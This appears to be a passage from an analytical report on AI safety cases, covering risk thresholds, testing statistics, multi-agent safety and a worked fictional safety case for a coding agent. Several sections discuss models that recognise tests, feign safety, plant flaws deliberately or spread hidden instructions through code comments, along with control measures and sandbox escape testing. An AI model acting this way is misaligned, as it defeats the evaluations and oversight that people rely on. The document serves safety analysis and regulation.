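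A regulator could also ask how much risk a release adds to what already exists. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. This is fair to a developer whose model offers criminals nothing they couldn't find in a library. But if each company compares its model with those already on sale, ten releases in a row can each add a risk of 1 in 10,000 and pass, even though together they add about 1 in 1,000. A regulator can prevent this by comparing every model with what was available on the same fixed date, or by setting a limit for all of them together, but then the last company to apply may find that its rivals have used up the allowance.

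### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The governor signed it in 2025, a year after vetoing the bill with the "positive safety determination". Anthropic used the same thresholds in a draft bill it showed to members of Congress in 2026, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico. Anthropic's draft would count only harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

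The numbers look like HSE's criterion for large accidents, but they have different consequences:

| | Harm | How likely | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's criterion | 50 or more deaths in one accident | More than once in 5,000 years | The risk is intolerable |
| California's law | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" | Large developers must assess the risk and publish how they manage it |
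| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable, imminent" | An outside evaluator must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, and the department may ask a judge to suspend the model |

Neither American text puts a number on likelihood, so one developer might consider a 1% chance of killing 50 people "material" while another considers it negligible. "Imminent" is stricter still, because a model that would probably help somebody build a weapon within five years might not qualify. The 50-casualty threshold in Anthropic's draft sets how big a disaster must be before the procedure applies. It doesn't make smaller disasters acceptable, although some critics accused technology firms of dictating an acceptable body count. The critics have a point about the effect, because the department could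 not use this procedure to stop a model if evaluators expected it to cause an accident that injured 40 people and did $500 million of damage.

For a safety case, the more important difference is who bears the burden of proof. HSE's scheme requires the operator to show that its risk is below the threshold, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to show a judge that the model's risk is above it. A developer whose risk was merely uncertain could therefore carry on under Anthropic's draft.

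Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who is sceptical of predictions of runaway AI progress, would rather regulate the closed loop in which AI improves AI without human involvement than set thresholds for harm, computing power or superintelligence. He considers the loop a more important and more tractable target. An inspector could at least check whether people are involved, but someone would have to define how much involvement is enough, as with ControlAI's ban on AI that improves AI.

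### How many tests a small number needs

Where a regulator does set a probability, a developer might hope to meet it by testing. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and testers run *n* independent trials that are representative of real use. The chance that they see no failures at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below some limit, they look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

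(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 100 cases. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million cases takes about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure. A chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day could meet that limit and still fail 100 times a day.

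Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. At the time, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in America. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no deadlier, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years. If the company changed the software in any important way during that time, it would be hard to justify counting the earlier miles.

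Road hazards aren't arranged to exploit a particular car's weaknesses, but attackers search for weaknesses in an AI system. This breaks the assumption that the trials represent real use. Suppose a model gives instructions for making a nerve agent only when the request takes the form of a recipe in an obscure dialect, which happens in one ordinary conversation in a billion. Testers who sample 3 million ordinary conversations have a 99.7% chance of missing the flaw. An attacker who discovers it, or reads about it online, can use it every time. The regulator therefore needs to know how much effort it takes to find such a flaw, and a count of clean trials contains almost no information about that.

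The sum can also fail because of the model. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave better than it otherwise would. If a model recognises a fraction *r* of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the remaining tests reveal anything, and the limit becomes

*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × (1 − *r*)).

If a model completes 3 million trials without a failure but recognises 99% of them as tests, the testers have only 30,000 useful trials. That is enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but not below one in a million. If the model recognises every trial, the testers have shown nothing about its behaviour outside testing. They usually don't know what fraction of the trials it recognises.

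Agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, add a further complication, because an agent's actions affect the situations it meets later. For example, an agent that writes to a supplier will get a reply that no tester prepared. Two versions of an agent that behave slightly differently may end up in quite different situations, so testers can't draw up a representative sample of situations without already knowing how the agent behaves.

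### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed that rival companies adopt the same thresholds. It began with an essay by its chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Models read text in fragments called tokens. If a model gives the token that actually comes next a probability *pₜ*, then over a passage of *T* tokens

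loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ ln *pₜ*, and perplexity = e^loss.

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He also expects models to become better at recognising tests. He therefore wants companies to commit to "common limits" that they will not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone.

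Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made this a company position in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their first principle is that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Their second is that a company should have to demonstrate that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. This would amount to a safety case at every step, although in September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had described fully rigorous safety cases for AI as something to aspire to. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

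Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the post didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. The post left society to decide how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as the post, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September even though this significantly hurt its competitive position. But a limit is weak if it can be moved without approval from anyone outside the companies.

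The choice of perplexity also drew an immediate objection. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. If two models predict the same page equally well, each with a total loss of 100, the one that splits the page into 100 tokens has an average loss of 1.0 per token. The one that splits it into 130 averages 0.77 and appears far more advanced. Companies could fix this by averaging over characters instead, but they would still need a common text to measure on, which all of them would have to keep out of their training data.

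Anthropic replied on 4 December. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's own losses but said they could not be compared with OpenAI's, because each company tests on its own code. He also objected that perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training, on text, before companies improve it by rewarding good answers. A common test would not solve that problem. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. A cap on perplexity alone would encourage companies to put more effort into the later stage, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Kaplan's post, unlike OpenAI's, discusses outside checks, including evaluators who work inside the companies.

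The monitoring milestone needs as much work as the limit. Pachocki's example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it doesn't include a standard for how well the successor must perform. A regulator could, for example, require a monitor to miss fewer than one in 1,000 of the harmful actions that testers plant. To show this by the 3/*n* rule, a company would have to plant about 3,000 harmful actions, and the monitor would have to catch every one. The result would hold only for the kinds of harmful action that the testers had thought of.

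## Fixing what the case covers, and why a general-purpose model makes this hard

A risk threshold applies to a system in use, so before reading the argument, a regulator has to settle the operating context, meaning the users, equipment and safeguards that the case assumes. Driverless cars are a useful comparison for AI because their makers have had to write down this context precisely and also depend on software that learns from data.

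### Drawing a boundary around a driverless car

A car company starts with the operational design domain, the conditions its driving system is built to handle. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes draft United Nations rules that would require a company to state the domain's geographic limits, kinds of road, speed limits, weather, light and other traffic. One domain might be the streets of central Phoenix with limits up to 45 miles an hour, by day or night, but not in a dust storm. If a storm blows in, the car has to detect it and stop safely.

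In 2020 the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. It sets no pass mark and leaves the choice of tests to the company, but it lists many hazards and common mistakes for the company to consider. It also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements of whether a claim still holds once the cars are on the road. For example, if a case claims that the car detects pedestrians in the rain early enough to stop, the company could count how often it detects one late. If this happens more often than the case predicted, the claim is wrong, even if the car has not hit anyone.

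Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published its own method for making safety cases. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises it as layered, credible and dynamic. Waymo looks for hazards in the car's design, its driving and the daily running of the service, and sets acceptance criteria for each layer. It separately checks whether the case itself is credible. At release, the claim that the cars are safe is a prediction, and Waymo expects to become more confident in it as the cars drive. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo also committed to applying these methods before entering new environments or operating conditions.

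California made safety cases compulsory for driverless vehicles in April 2026. Until then, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the nearest equivalent was a voluntary federal self-assessment that no official approved. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defines a safety case in *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* as covering the intended use, the likely hazards, the domain, and how the company tests for unsafe situations it has not yet identified. To deploy its cars, a company must certify under the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* that they are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside the domain.

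An ordinary car also needs at least 50,000 test miles with a driver at the wheel and another 50,000 without one. These miles alone are weak evidence of safety. By the 3/*n* rule, 100,000 miles without a serious crash would show only that such crashes happen less than about once every 33,000 miles, whereas human drivers in Waymo's cities have one about every 4.8 million. The DMV therefore has to rely mainly on the company's argument. It sees a description of the evidence rather than all of it, and Covington points out that the rules never define the "unreasonable risk" that the case must rule out.

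The UN's vehicle forum adopted its own rules, also built around a safety case, on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. A car must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but the draft that Sidley examined contained no numerical performance limits. The rules come as two texts under separate treaties. Each country decides how to apply the first. The second, on vehicle approvals, cannot take effect before late January 2027, because the treaty's members have six months from 30 July to object, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026).

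A fixed domain also lets a company accumulate meaningful evidence. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just short of the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. They had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58. The comparison depends heavily on place, because human drivers have serious crashes almost four times as often per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The human figures also leave out freeways. A good record on Phoenix's streets is therefore weak evidence about safety on San Francisco's streets, and even weaker evidence about safety on freeways.

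### Taking a general-purpose model through the same steps

If the developer of a frontier model had to fill in California's form, it would struggle with the first entry, the intended use. "Answering questions and carrying out tasks on a computer" is accurate but excludes almost nothing. One customer may use the model to mark homework while another has it write control software for a power station. The developer can forbid some uses in its terms of service, but the model would still be capable of them. The developer can also train the model to refuse, or filter its answers, but then it has to show that those safeguards work against people trying to get around them.

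A general-purpose model also has more difficulty detecting when it is outside the boundary. A self-driving car can measure its position and the rain on its windscreen, but a model usually has only text to judge from. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask the same question about a virus in the same words.

The developer next lists the hazards, which is harder for a general-purpose model than for a car. Traffic varies endlessly, but a car can only harm people it can reach, and most of its accidents resemble earlier ones. The model can contribute to fraud, hacking or a bad medical decision, and users keep finding new uses for it. A developer can therefore list hundreds of hazards and still have no good reason to think the list is nearly complete.

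A general-purpose model can have abilities that nobody designed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such abilities as "discovered after training rather than defined before it". A car company knows its car's functions before release, but an AI developer may well find out that a model it trained to write software is also good at breaking into it.

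Customers then change the system by connecting the model to email, databases or payment systems, and by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples). If a developer offers 30 tools that customers can switch on or off, there are more than a billion (2³⁰) possible combinations. Testers can cover many of them by switching on all 30, which gives the model the most options, but a customer may connect a 31st tool that the testers have never seen.

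Lee and colleagues point out that many organisations build on a model owned by someone else, who may also update it without notice. Suppose the town council has a good safety case for the AI agent that pays its invoices. If the developer replaces the underlying model overnight, the council will have tested an agent that it no longer runs.

Finally, the model has no safety record like Waymo's for the disasters that matter most. Suppose one kind of biological attack happens once a century without AI, and a new model doubles the rate. The chance of a year without an attack falls from about 99% to 98%, so the developer learns almost nothing from a year without one. Even for more ordinary tasks, there may be no reliable standard. Lee and colleagues observe that developers often compare an AI system with the people or software it replaces, which nobody may ever have certified as safe. A finding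 that the new system is no worse would then be weak evidence that either is safe enough.

### When one agent becomes a team

An operating context also has to state how many agents will work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested each program on another 100, 28 of them sepsis cases.

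Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case of sepsis was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of the cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Nobody could achieve both. Catching 27 of the 28 cases costs at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The agents therefore had to decide which goal to give up. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught.

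The researchers compared a lone agent doing the whole job with a manager that divided it among eight coders, who couldn't message one another. They typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

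The pattern reversed on a second task, in which the agents had to build a news recommender that attracted readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview's teams scored 3 points worse than the lone agent, while the other models' teams scored between 12 and 17 points worse. A developer could not have predicted the teams' results on one task from their results on the other, or from tests of single agents.

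The transcripts suggest that responsibility became diluted. Each coder looked after its own module, so the teams were less likely to run the whole program on real records, notice that it was missing sick patients, and try to fix it. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the lone agent's average advantage on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4. This explanation fitted the recommender less well.

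Giving the agents a group chat did not consistently close the gap, and neither did having them review one another's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The approach that worked best was to put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, this combination brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. On the recommender, it helped most models, but Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short of that level. A similar combination, with an independent ethics lead, also worked best when teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals.

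The study covers one company's models, and both programming tasks force a choice between safety and another goal. It also uses the lone agent's choice as the standard, though a lone agent can choose badly too. Even so, a 59-point gap is large enough that a regulator should not accept tests of one agent as evidence about a team. If a safety case covers a team, its operating context should specify the number of agents, who may communicate with whom, and which agent is responsible for the result.

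### Making the case smaller

Developers can narrow their claims by writing a separate case for each area of risk, such as hacking or biological weapons. They can then choose tests and recruit experts for a specific danger, and don't have to predict every use of the model. The sample argument from Britain's AI Security Institute, that a model cannot mount serious cyberattacks, is one such case. But a set of these cases doesn't cover a danger that nobody listed, and it can miss dangers that span several areas, such as an attack that combines hacking with skilful deception of staff. The risks allowed in each case also add up, as they do over a series of releases.

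A developer or its customer could instead write one case per deployment, which comes closest to the car's domain. The council's agent has a short list of permitted actions and a spending cap, so the reviewer has a manageable system to examine. But a model with 50,000 business customers might need 50,000 cases. The developer could write a common part about the model and leave each customer to cover its own tools and safeguards. The customer would then depend on the developer for evidence it can't check. Even if each case were sound, the cases might still miss an effect of all the deployments together, for example if thousands of purchasing agents reacted to the same false report at once.

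Restricting access reduces the range of users. A developer might first offer a model with strong hacking skills only to security firms whose identity it has checked, and extend access as evidence comes in, much as California requires self-driving cars to operate with a driver at the wheel before it allows them to operate without one. This delays the benefits for everyone else and lets the developer decide who receives them. The case must also cover stolen passwords and dishonest employees at approved firms.

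The most thorough remedy is to build a narrower system, if developers can make one and customers will accept it. For example, the safety case for a model that can only read invoices would not need to address the risk of it helping someone make a pathogen.

A separate safety case for each deployment seems the best of these options for an agent that works inside one organisation, because ordinary software can enforce much of the boundary. This approach offers little for a public chatbot that can browse the web, since the deployment is almost as open-ended as the model. For that kind of chatbot, a regulator would have to rely on safety cases for particular risks, combined with limits on who can use the most dangerous abilities.

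### When a case should expire

Even a narrow safety case describes the system at only one moment. California's DMV writes in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that a company must refine its safety case throughout the life of the driving system. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) is an early proposal for doing this with AI. It borrows safety performance indicators from UL 4600 and links them to the claims in a case, so that software can flag a claim for review when a measurement no longer supports it. For example, if a case claims that a model fails a set of hacking tasks and the model later scores better on them, the software would flag that claim and every conclusion that depends on it.

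The EU's Code of Practice turns a similar idea into a commitment for the companies that sign it. They must update the report on a model's risks when they have reason to think that their grounds for accepting those risks no longer hold. The Code and California's rules respond differently to the same kinds of change:

| Change | California's driverless cars | The EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Wider use | New areas, road types or hours need an updated case and approval first | Updated report if the change is material |
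| New equipment | A new make or model of vehicle needs an updated case and approval first | Updated report before release if new tools undermine the earlier reasoning |
| New software or abilities | Not among the seven changes that need approval | Updated report before release if the change undermines the earlier reasoning |
| Serious incident | The DMV may restrict or suspend the permit if it finds an unreasonable risk | Updated report if the incident undermines the earlier reasoning |
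| Passing time | A deployment permit has no end date | Updated report at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions |

California's list suits a product whose purpose stays the same while its surroundings change. It would work badly for a general-purpose model because the most important changes are often in the software. The Code covers software changes but leaves the company to judge whether they are material, whereas a company under California's rules can check the list to see whether it needs approval.

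A regulator could combine the two by requiring each safety case to list its own expiry conditions. The council's case might lapse if anyone gives the agent a new tool, if the developer changes the model, if the agent makes a payment it should have refused, or if the bank removes its cap. Removing the cap would leave the agent unchanged but make one of the case's assumptions false. Assumptions about attackers can also become false, for instance when someone publishes a new method of getting past a model's safeguards.

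Too many conditions would make the developer rewrite the case every week. A regulator could let small updates through after a few standard tests, as long as the developer compares each version with the last one that had a full review, so that small increases in risk can't accumulate unnoticed. The regulator also has to decide what happens when a case expires. A taxi company can park its cars, but hospitals and businesses may depend on a model at all hours. If the developer keeps an older version ready, with a case that is still valid, customers can switch to it while the developer fixes the newer version.

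### Models that nobody can recall

None of these arrangements works once a developer releases a model's weights (its trained parameters), because anyone can then download the model and run it on their own computers. Under California's rules, a company has two minutes to direct its cars out of an area after an emergency official sends a message. The developer of an open-weight model can't direct the copies this way, and it may not know who has them.

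This changes what the case has to establish. For a model on the company's own servers, the developer can argue that the risk is acceptable with a particular filter, a particular set of tools and a monitor that suspends suspicious accounts. Whoever downloads the weights can leave out the filter and the monitor, connect any tool, and train the model to stop refusing. The operating context then includes every modification that someone could afford to make. If *M* is the set of those modifications, the claim becomes

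max over *m* in *M* of risk(*m*) ≤ acceptance threshold.

The worst version has to be acceptable, and *M* grows as people invent better tools and cheaper training methods. A case for a hosted model can expire, and the company can withdraw the model. Nobody can undo a release of open weights if the case for it turns out to be wrong, so that case needs a larger margin at the start.

In practice, most of the argument has to rest on what the model cannot do, even after modification. Testers would need to fine-tune it for the dangerous task, with at least as much money and skill as a plausible attacker, and allow for better methods in future. A small model that is still very bad at designing pathogens after such training could pass. If a model already has the ability but has learned to refuse, the developer would have to show that nobody could affordably undo the refusals, or that the ability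 would cause little harm whoever used it.

Open weights solve one of the problems that Lee and colleagues describe, because a hospital that downloads a model can keep the same version for years without unexpected updates. The hospital may therefore find it easier to write a lasting safety case for its own use of the model than the developer does for releasing it. A regulator would have to assess the two cases separately, because the hospital's covers one copy under its own control, while the developer's has to cover all the others.

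## Building the argument from claims to evidence

Once a regulator has set the acceptance threshold and a developer has described the operating context, the developer has to argue that the system stays below that threshold in that context. For example, a fictional company wants to sell Patchwork, an AI agent that repairs and updates business software. The company runs a small model on its own servers, and customers' programs send the model jobs through an interface called an API. For each job, a copy of Patchwork gets a separate workspace where it can read and edit files, run tests and propose changes. One of the customer's programmers approves every change before it goes into use.

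### From the whole system to its risks

Clymer and colleagues divide the work into six steps, modelled on the methods engineers use to trace how each part of a machine might fail. For Patchwork, they would go like this:

1. Define the whole system and the decision. The system includes every copy of the model, the software around the copies, and the staff who look into suspicious activity. The decision is whether to sell Patchwork to 2,000 business customers for six months.
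2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes. "No catastrophe" is too vague to test, so the company lists events that an observer could recognise, such as a customer using Patchwork to break into a hospital's network.
3. Justify the assumptions about the surroundings. These don't depend on how the AI behaves. One is that outsiders can't steal the model's weights, and the company could hire auditors to try.
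4. Divide the system into subsystems small enough to study, such as one copy of Patchwork and the program that checks its output.
5. Estimate the risk from subsystems that act alone.
6. Estimate the risk from subsystems that act together.

For step 5, a reviewer might assume that each of *n* copies has the same independent chance *p* of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does so is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and there are 10,000 copies, disaster is almost certain. Clymer and colleagues reject this calculation because a company that catches one copy misbehaving won't leave the rest running. Suppose it shuts down every copy the first time it catches an attempt to cause serious harm, and restarts them only after a reviewer has approved the safety case again. Each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the company catches it with probability *c*, and otherwise it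 fails unnoticed. The chance that an attempt succeeds before the company catches one is at most

*s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)*s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)²*s* + … = *s* / (*s* + *c*).

If *s* is 1 in 1,000 and *c* is 1 in 5, this comes to about 1 in 200, however many attempts there are. The developer multiplies it by the chance that at least one copy makes an attempt.

The formula assumes that attempts come one at a time and independently. A copy that fails unnoticed may learn how the safeguards work, which makes its next attempt more likely to succeed. If thousands of copies act in the same minute, the company has no time to react to the first.

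Step 6 covers dangers such as copies of an AI acting simultaneously, pooling what they know, or threatening to stop work that hospitals and power grids depend on. The copies needn't all have bad intentions from the start, because someone could hide an instruction in a program's comments for any AI that reads it to do something harmful and copy the comment into other files. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't easily test thousands of copies together. They suggest measuring how a group's abilities grow as it expands from 10 copies to 100 and then 1,000, and monitoring what the copies communicate. Even small groups can behave unexpectedly, as the experiment with teams of Claude models and sepsis patients showed.

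### Four reasons a robber might not steal a diamond

In steps 5 and 6 the developer needs reasons to believe that the unacceptable outcomes won't happen. Clymer and colleagues explain their four families of argument by comparing the AI system to a robber and the disaster to the theft of a diamond.

An inability argument holds that an AI system couldn't cause a particular harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. Testers work out how someone could cause the harm and design safer tasks that require the same abilities. They then train the model to do those tasks and show that it still fails. Testers also have to argue that the model will keep failing for as long as the company sells it, and that they are about as good at finding dangerous uses as the people who would misuse it.

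An AI system may be capable of causing harm but be prevented from doing so by restrictions such as limited access and monitoring. In a control argument, the developer argues that neither the system nor its users can get past these restrictions. The developer must also keep the model's weights secure, because a thief could run the model without the restrictions.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system is able and free to cause harm but reliably won't. The developer has to show that the system behaves well across a wide range of situations and will continue to do so in use. Users may try harder than testers to make it misbehave, and a rare input that testers never tried may trigger terrible behavior. The system could also be pretending to be safe until it has an opportunity to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest two ways to rule this out: show directly that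 the system isn't pretending, or examine its internal workings to find out whether it represents its own actions as harmless. In 2024, they expected both to require fundamental research advances.

A deference argument relies on an AI adviser's judgement that a system is safe, much as a diamond's owner might rely on the manager of a security firm who says the diamond is safe. The adviser has to be at least as good a judge of safety as the human officials and report its judgements honestly, so the developer first needs a trustworthiness argument about the adviser. Regulators would most want such advice on questions too difficult for people, where people can't check whether the adviser is right.

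Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the families in this order as AI became more powerful. They rated sixteen examples of arguments for how soon a developer could use them, how much confidence they could give, and how powerful a system they could cover. None got top marks on all three. Tests of dangerous abilities did well on the first two but poorly on the third, because a system that could automate half of all mental work would probably have some dangerous abilities. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that Astra might have reached the company's highest rating for hacking, which suggests that the inability argument is already becoming unusable for the strongest models. The maker of Patchwork can still try it because its model is small.

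### Choosing the kind of claim

A developer also has to decide how to word each claim. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related methods and sorted the claims into three kinds:

| Kind of claim | What the developer asserts | A version for Patchwork |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion-based | The system is safe, or at least as safe as something else | Its code contains no more dangerous flaws than code written by people |
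| Constrained | The system is safe under stated conditions | It is safe for identified businesses working on their own programs |
| Capability-limited | The system is safe because there is something it cannot do | It can use only four tools |

Arguments in a safety case can be grouped by how they support their claims. A developer can argue that several layers of protection together meet the requirement, that the system is no worse than a comparable one, or that the estimated risk is below a threshold. A developer can also argue that engineers have found and removed the cause of a failure, that a limit on the system's ability holds, or that the system follows a recognised standard. Evidence falls into seven families: tests and user studies, comparisons with other systems, mathematical models of risk, expert judgement, formal proofs, records from real use, and studies of a model's internal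 workings.

Lee and colleagues also identify the kind of reasoning each argument uses, so a reviewer knows where to look for mistakes. If Patchwork's software blocks all outside connections, we can deduce that no copy can send a customer's files to a stranger, and the reviewer need only check that the block works. An argument from test results is a generalisation, so the reviewer asks whether the tests resemble real use. When engineers say they have fixed the cause of a crash, they are relying on the best explanation they have found, so the reviewer looks for other explanations.

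Lee and colleagues classify a model's trained refusals as a limit on its capability, alongside a lack of knowledge. Clymer and colleagues would put refusals under trustworthiness, because the model could do the harmful thing but doesn't. The second approach is safer for a regulator. Further training can remove a refusal, and a developer who calls it an inability may skip the evidence that a trustworthiness argument needs.

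Lee and colleagues found that many claims of being "no worse than" another system set no numerical limit. Many cases also left out how recent or independent the evidence was, or whether anyone could reproduce it.

### A complete case for Patchwork

The company can write its safety case with these parts. All the figures are invented. Each argument and assumption has its own line so that a reviewer can score it separately.

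- Claim 0 (the top claim): For six months after release, in the stated operating context, Patchwork adds at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a cyber incident that costs £10 million or more.
  - Argument 0: Such an incident could come about in four ways, and claims 1 to 4 deal with one each. The company allows a risk of 2 in 10,000 for each and another 2 in 10,000 for anything it has missed, which adds up to 1 in 1,000. Claim 5 covers what happens if another claim stops being true.
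  - Evidence 0: A report by twelve outside specialists, who looked for other ways and estimated the risk that remains if each claim is true.
  - Assumption 0: Dangers that nobody has thought of add no more than 2 in 10,000.
  - Claim 1: Even without safeguards, the model cannot help an amateur attack computer systems as well as a junior security professional could.
    - Argument 1: Testing real attacks would be dangerous, so the company uses 200 practice tasks instead. A model that solves far fewer of them than a junior professional cannot raise an amateur to that level.
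    - Evidence 1a: Test results. The model solved 14 tasks, junior professionals solved 90 on average, and the company had set the limit at 40.
    - Evidence 1b: A record, checked by outsiders, of the training and tools that testers used to get the best out of the model.
    - Assumption 1: The tasks resemble real attacks, and no new technique will take the model past 40 within six months.
  - Claim 2: No copy of Patchwork can reach a computer outside its workspace.
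    - Argument 2: Ordinary software blocks all other connections whatever the model does, so a copy could get out only through a fault in that software.
    - Evidence 2a: An outside firm's inspection of the software and its settings.
    - Evidence 2b: A report on 500 attempts by testers to get out, all of which failed.
    - Assumption 2: No employee changes the settings, and nobody steals the weights.
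  - Claim 3: Patchwork's changes put dangerous flaws into customers' working programs no more often than changes by the customers' own programmers.
    - Argument 3: A scanning program and then a human programmer check each change. If no more flaws get through than with human work, using Patchwork adds no risk.
    - Evidence 3a: A comparison of 3,000 changes by Patchwork with 3,000 by people, in which the examiners didn't know which were which.
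    - Evidence 3b: Records of how long programmers spend checking each change.
    - Assumption 3: Customers go on checking carefully and don't make many more changes than before.
  - Claim 4: Copies that work for different customers cannot spread harmful instructions to one another.
    - Argument 4: Copies cannot exchange messages. An instruction could spread only through code that several customers share, and a filter searches that code for hidden instructions.
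    - Evidence 4a: A map of every route by which data can pass between workspaces.
    - Evidence 4b: A trial in which staff planted self-copying instructions in one of 1,000 mock workspaces and found none in the others.
    - Assumption 4: Attackers don't find a wording that gets past the filter.
  - Claim 5: If any of claims 1 to 4 stops being true, the company will suspend Patchwork before serious harm occurs.
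    - Argument 5: Software watches for a warning sign linked to each claim, and the manager on duty can suspend Patchwork alone. The company can notice, decide and halt the agent faster than it could do serious harm.
    - Evidence 5a: Tests of the warning signs on simulated incidents.
    - Evidence 5b: Records of three unannounced drills, the slowest of which took 40 minutes.
    - Assumption 5: Serious harm takes more than an hour, and managers will accept the lost sales.

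Claim 1 is an inability argument, and claims 2 and 4 are control arguments. Claim 3 is a comparison that also relies on a trustworthiness argument the company hasn't written down. The trial measured flaws that Patchwork made by accident. A model that planted flaws deliberately could behave well in the trial and later choose flaws that the checkers tend to miss. Assumption 3 could also easily fail, because customers buy a coding agent to get more done. If they make ten times as many changes, the same rate of flaws produces ten times as many flaws.

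The step from the claims to the top-level figure of 1 in 1,000 is even weaker. No test shows that a model that solves 14 of 200 practice tasks has a misuse risk below 2 in 10,000, so the company relies on the specialists' estimates.

### A published argument with a piece missing

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, avoided that problem by leaving the number out. They thought that attaching test results to a numerical threshold would suggest a precision that nobody could yet achieve. Their template is for an inability argument about hacking, and developers can fill in the details for their own model. Simplified, it runs like this:

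- The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
  - It poses no unacceptable risk of conventional cyberattacks.
    - It cannot raise a technical amateur to the level of a junior professional in finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure.
      - It scores below the junior professional's level on two sets of practice tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them.
        - The results are accurate, and the testers brought out the model's full ability.
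  - It poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

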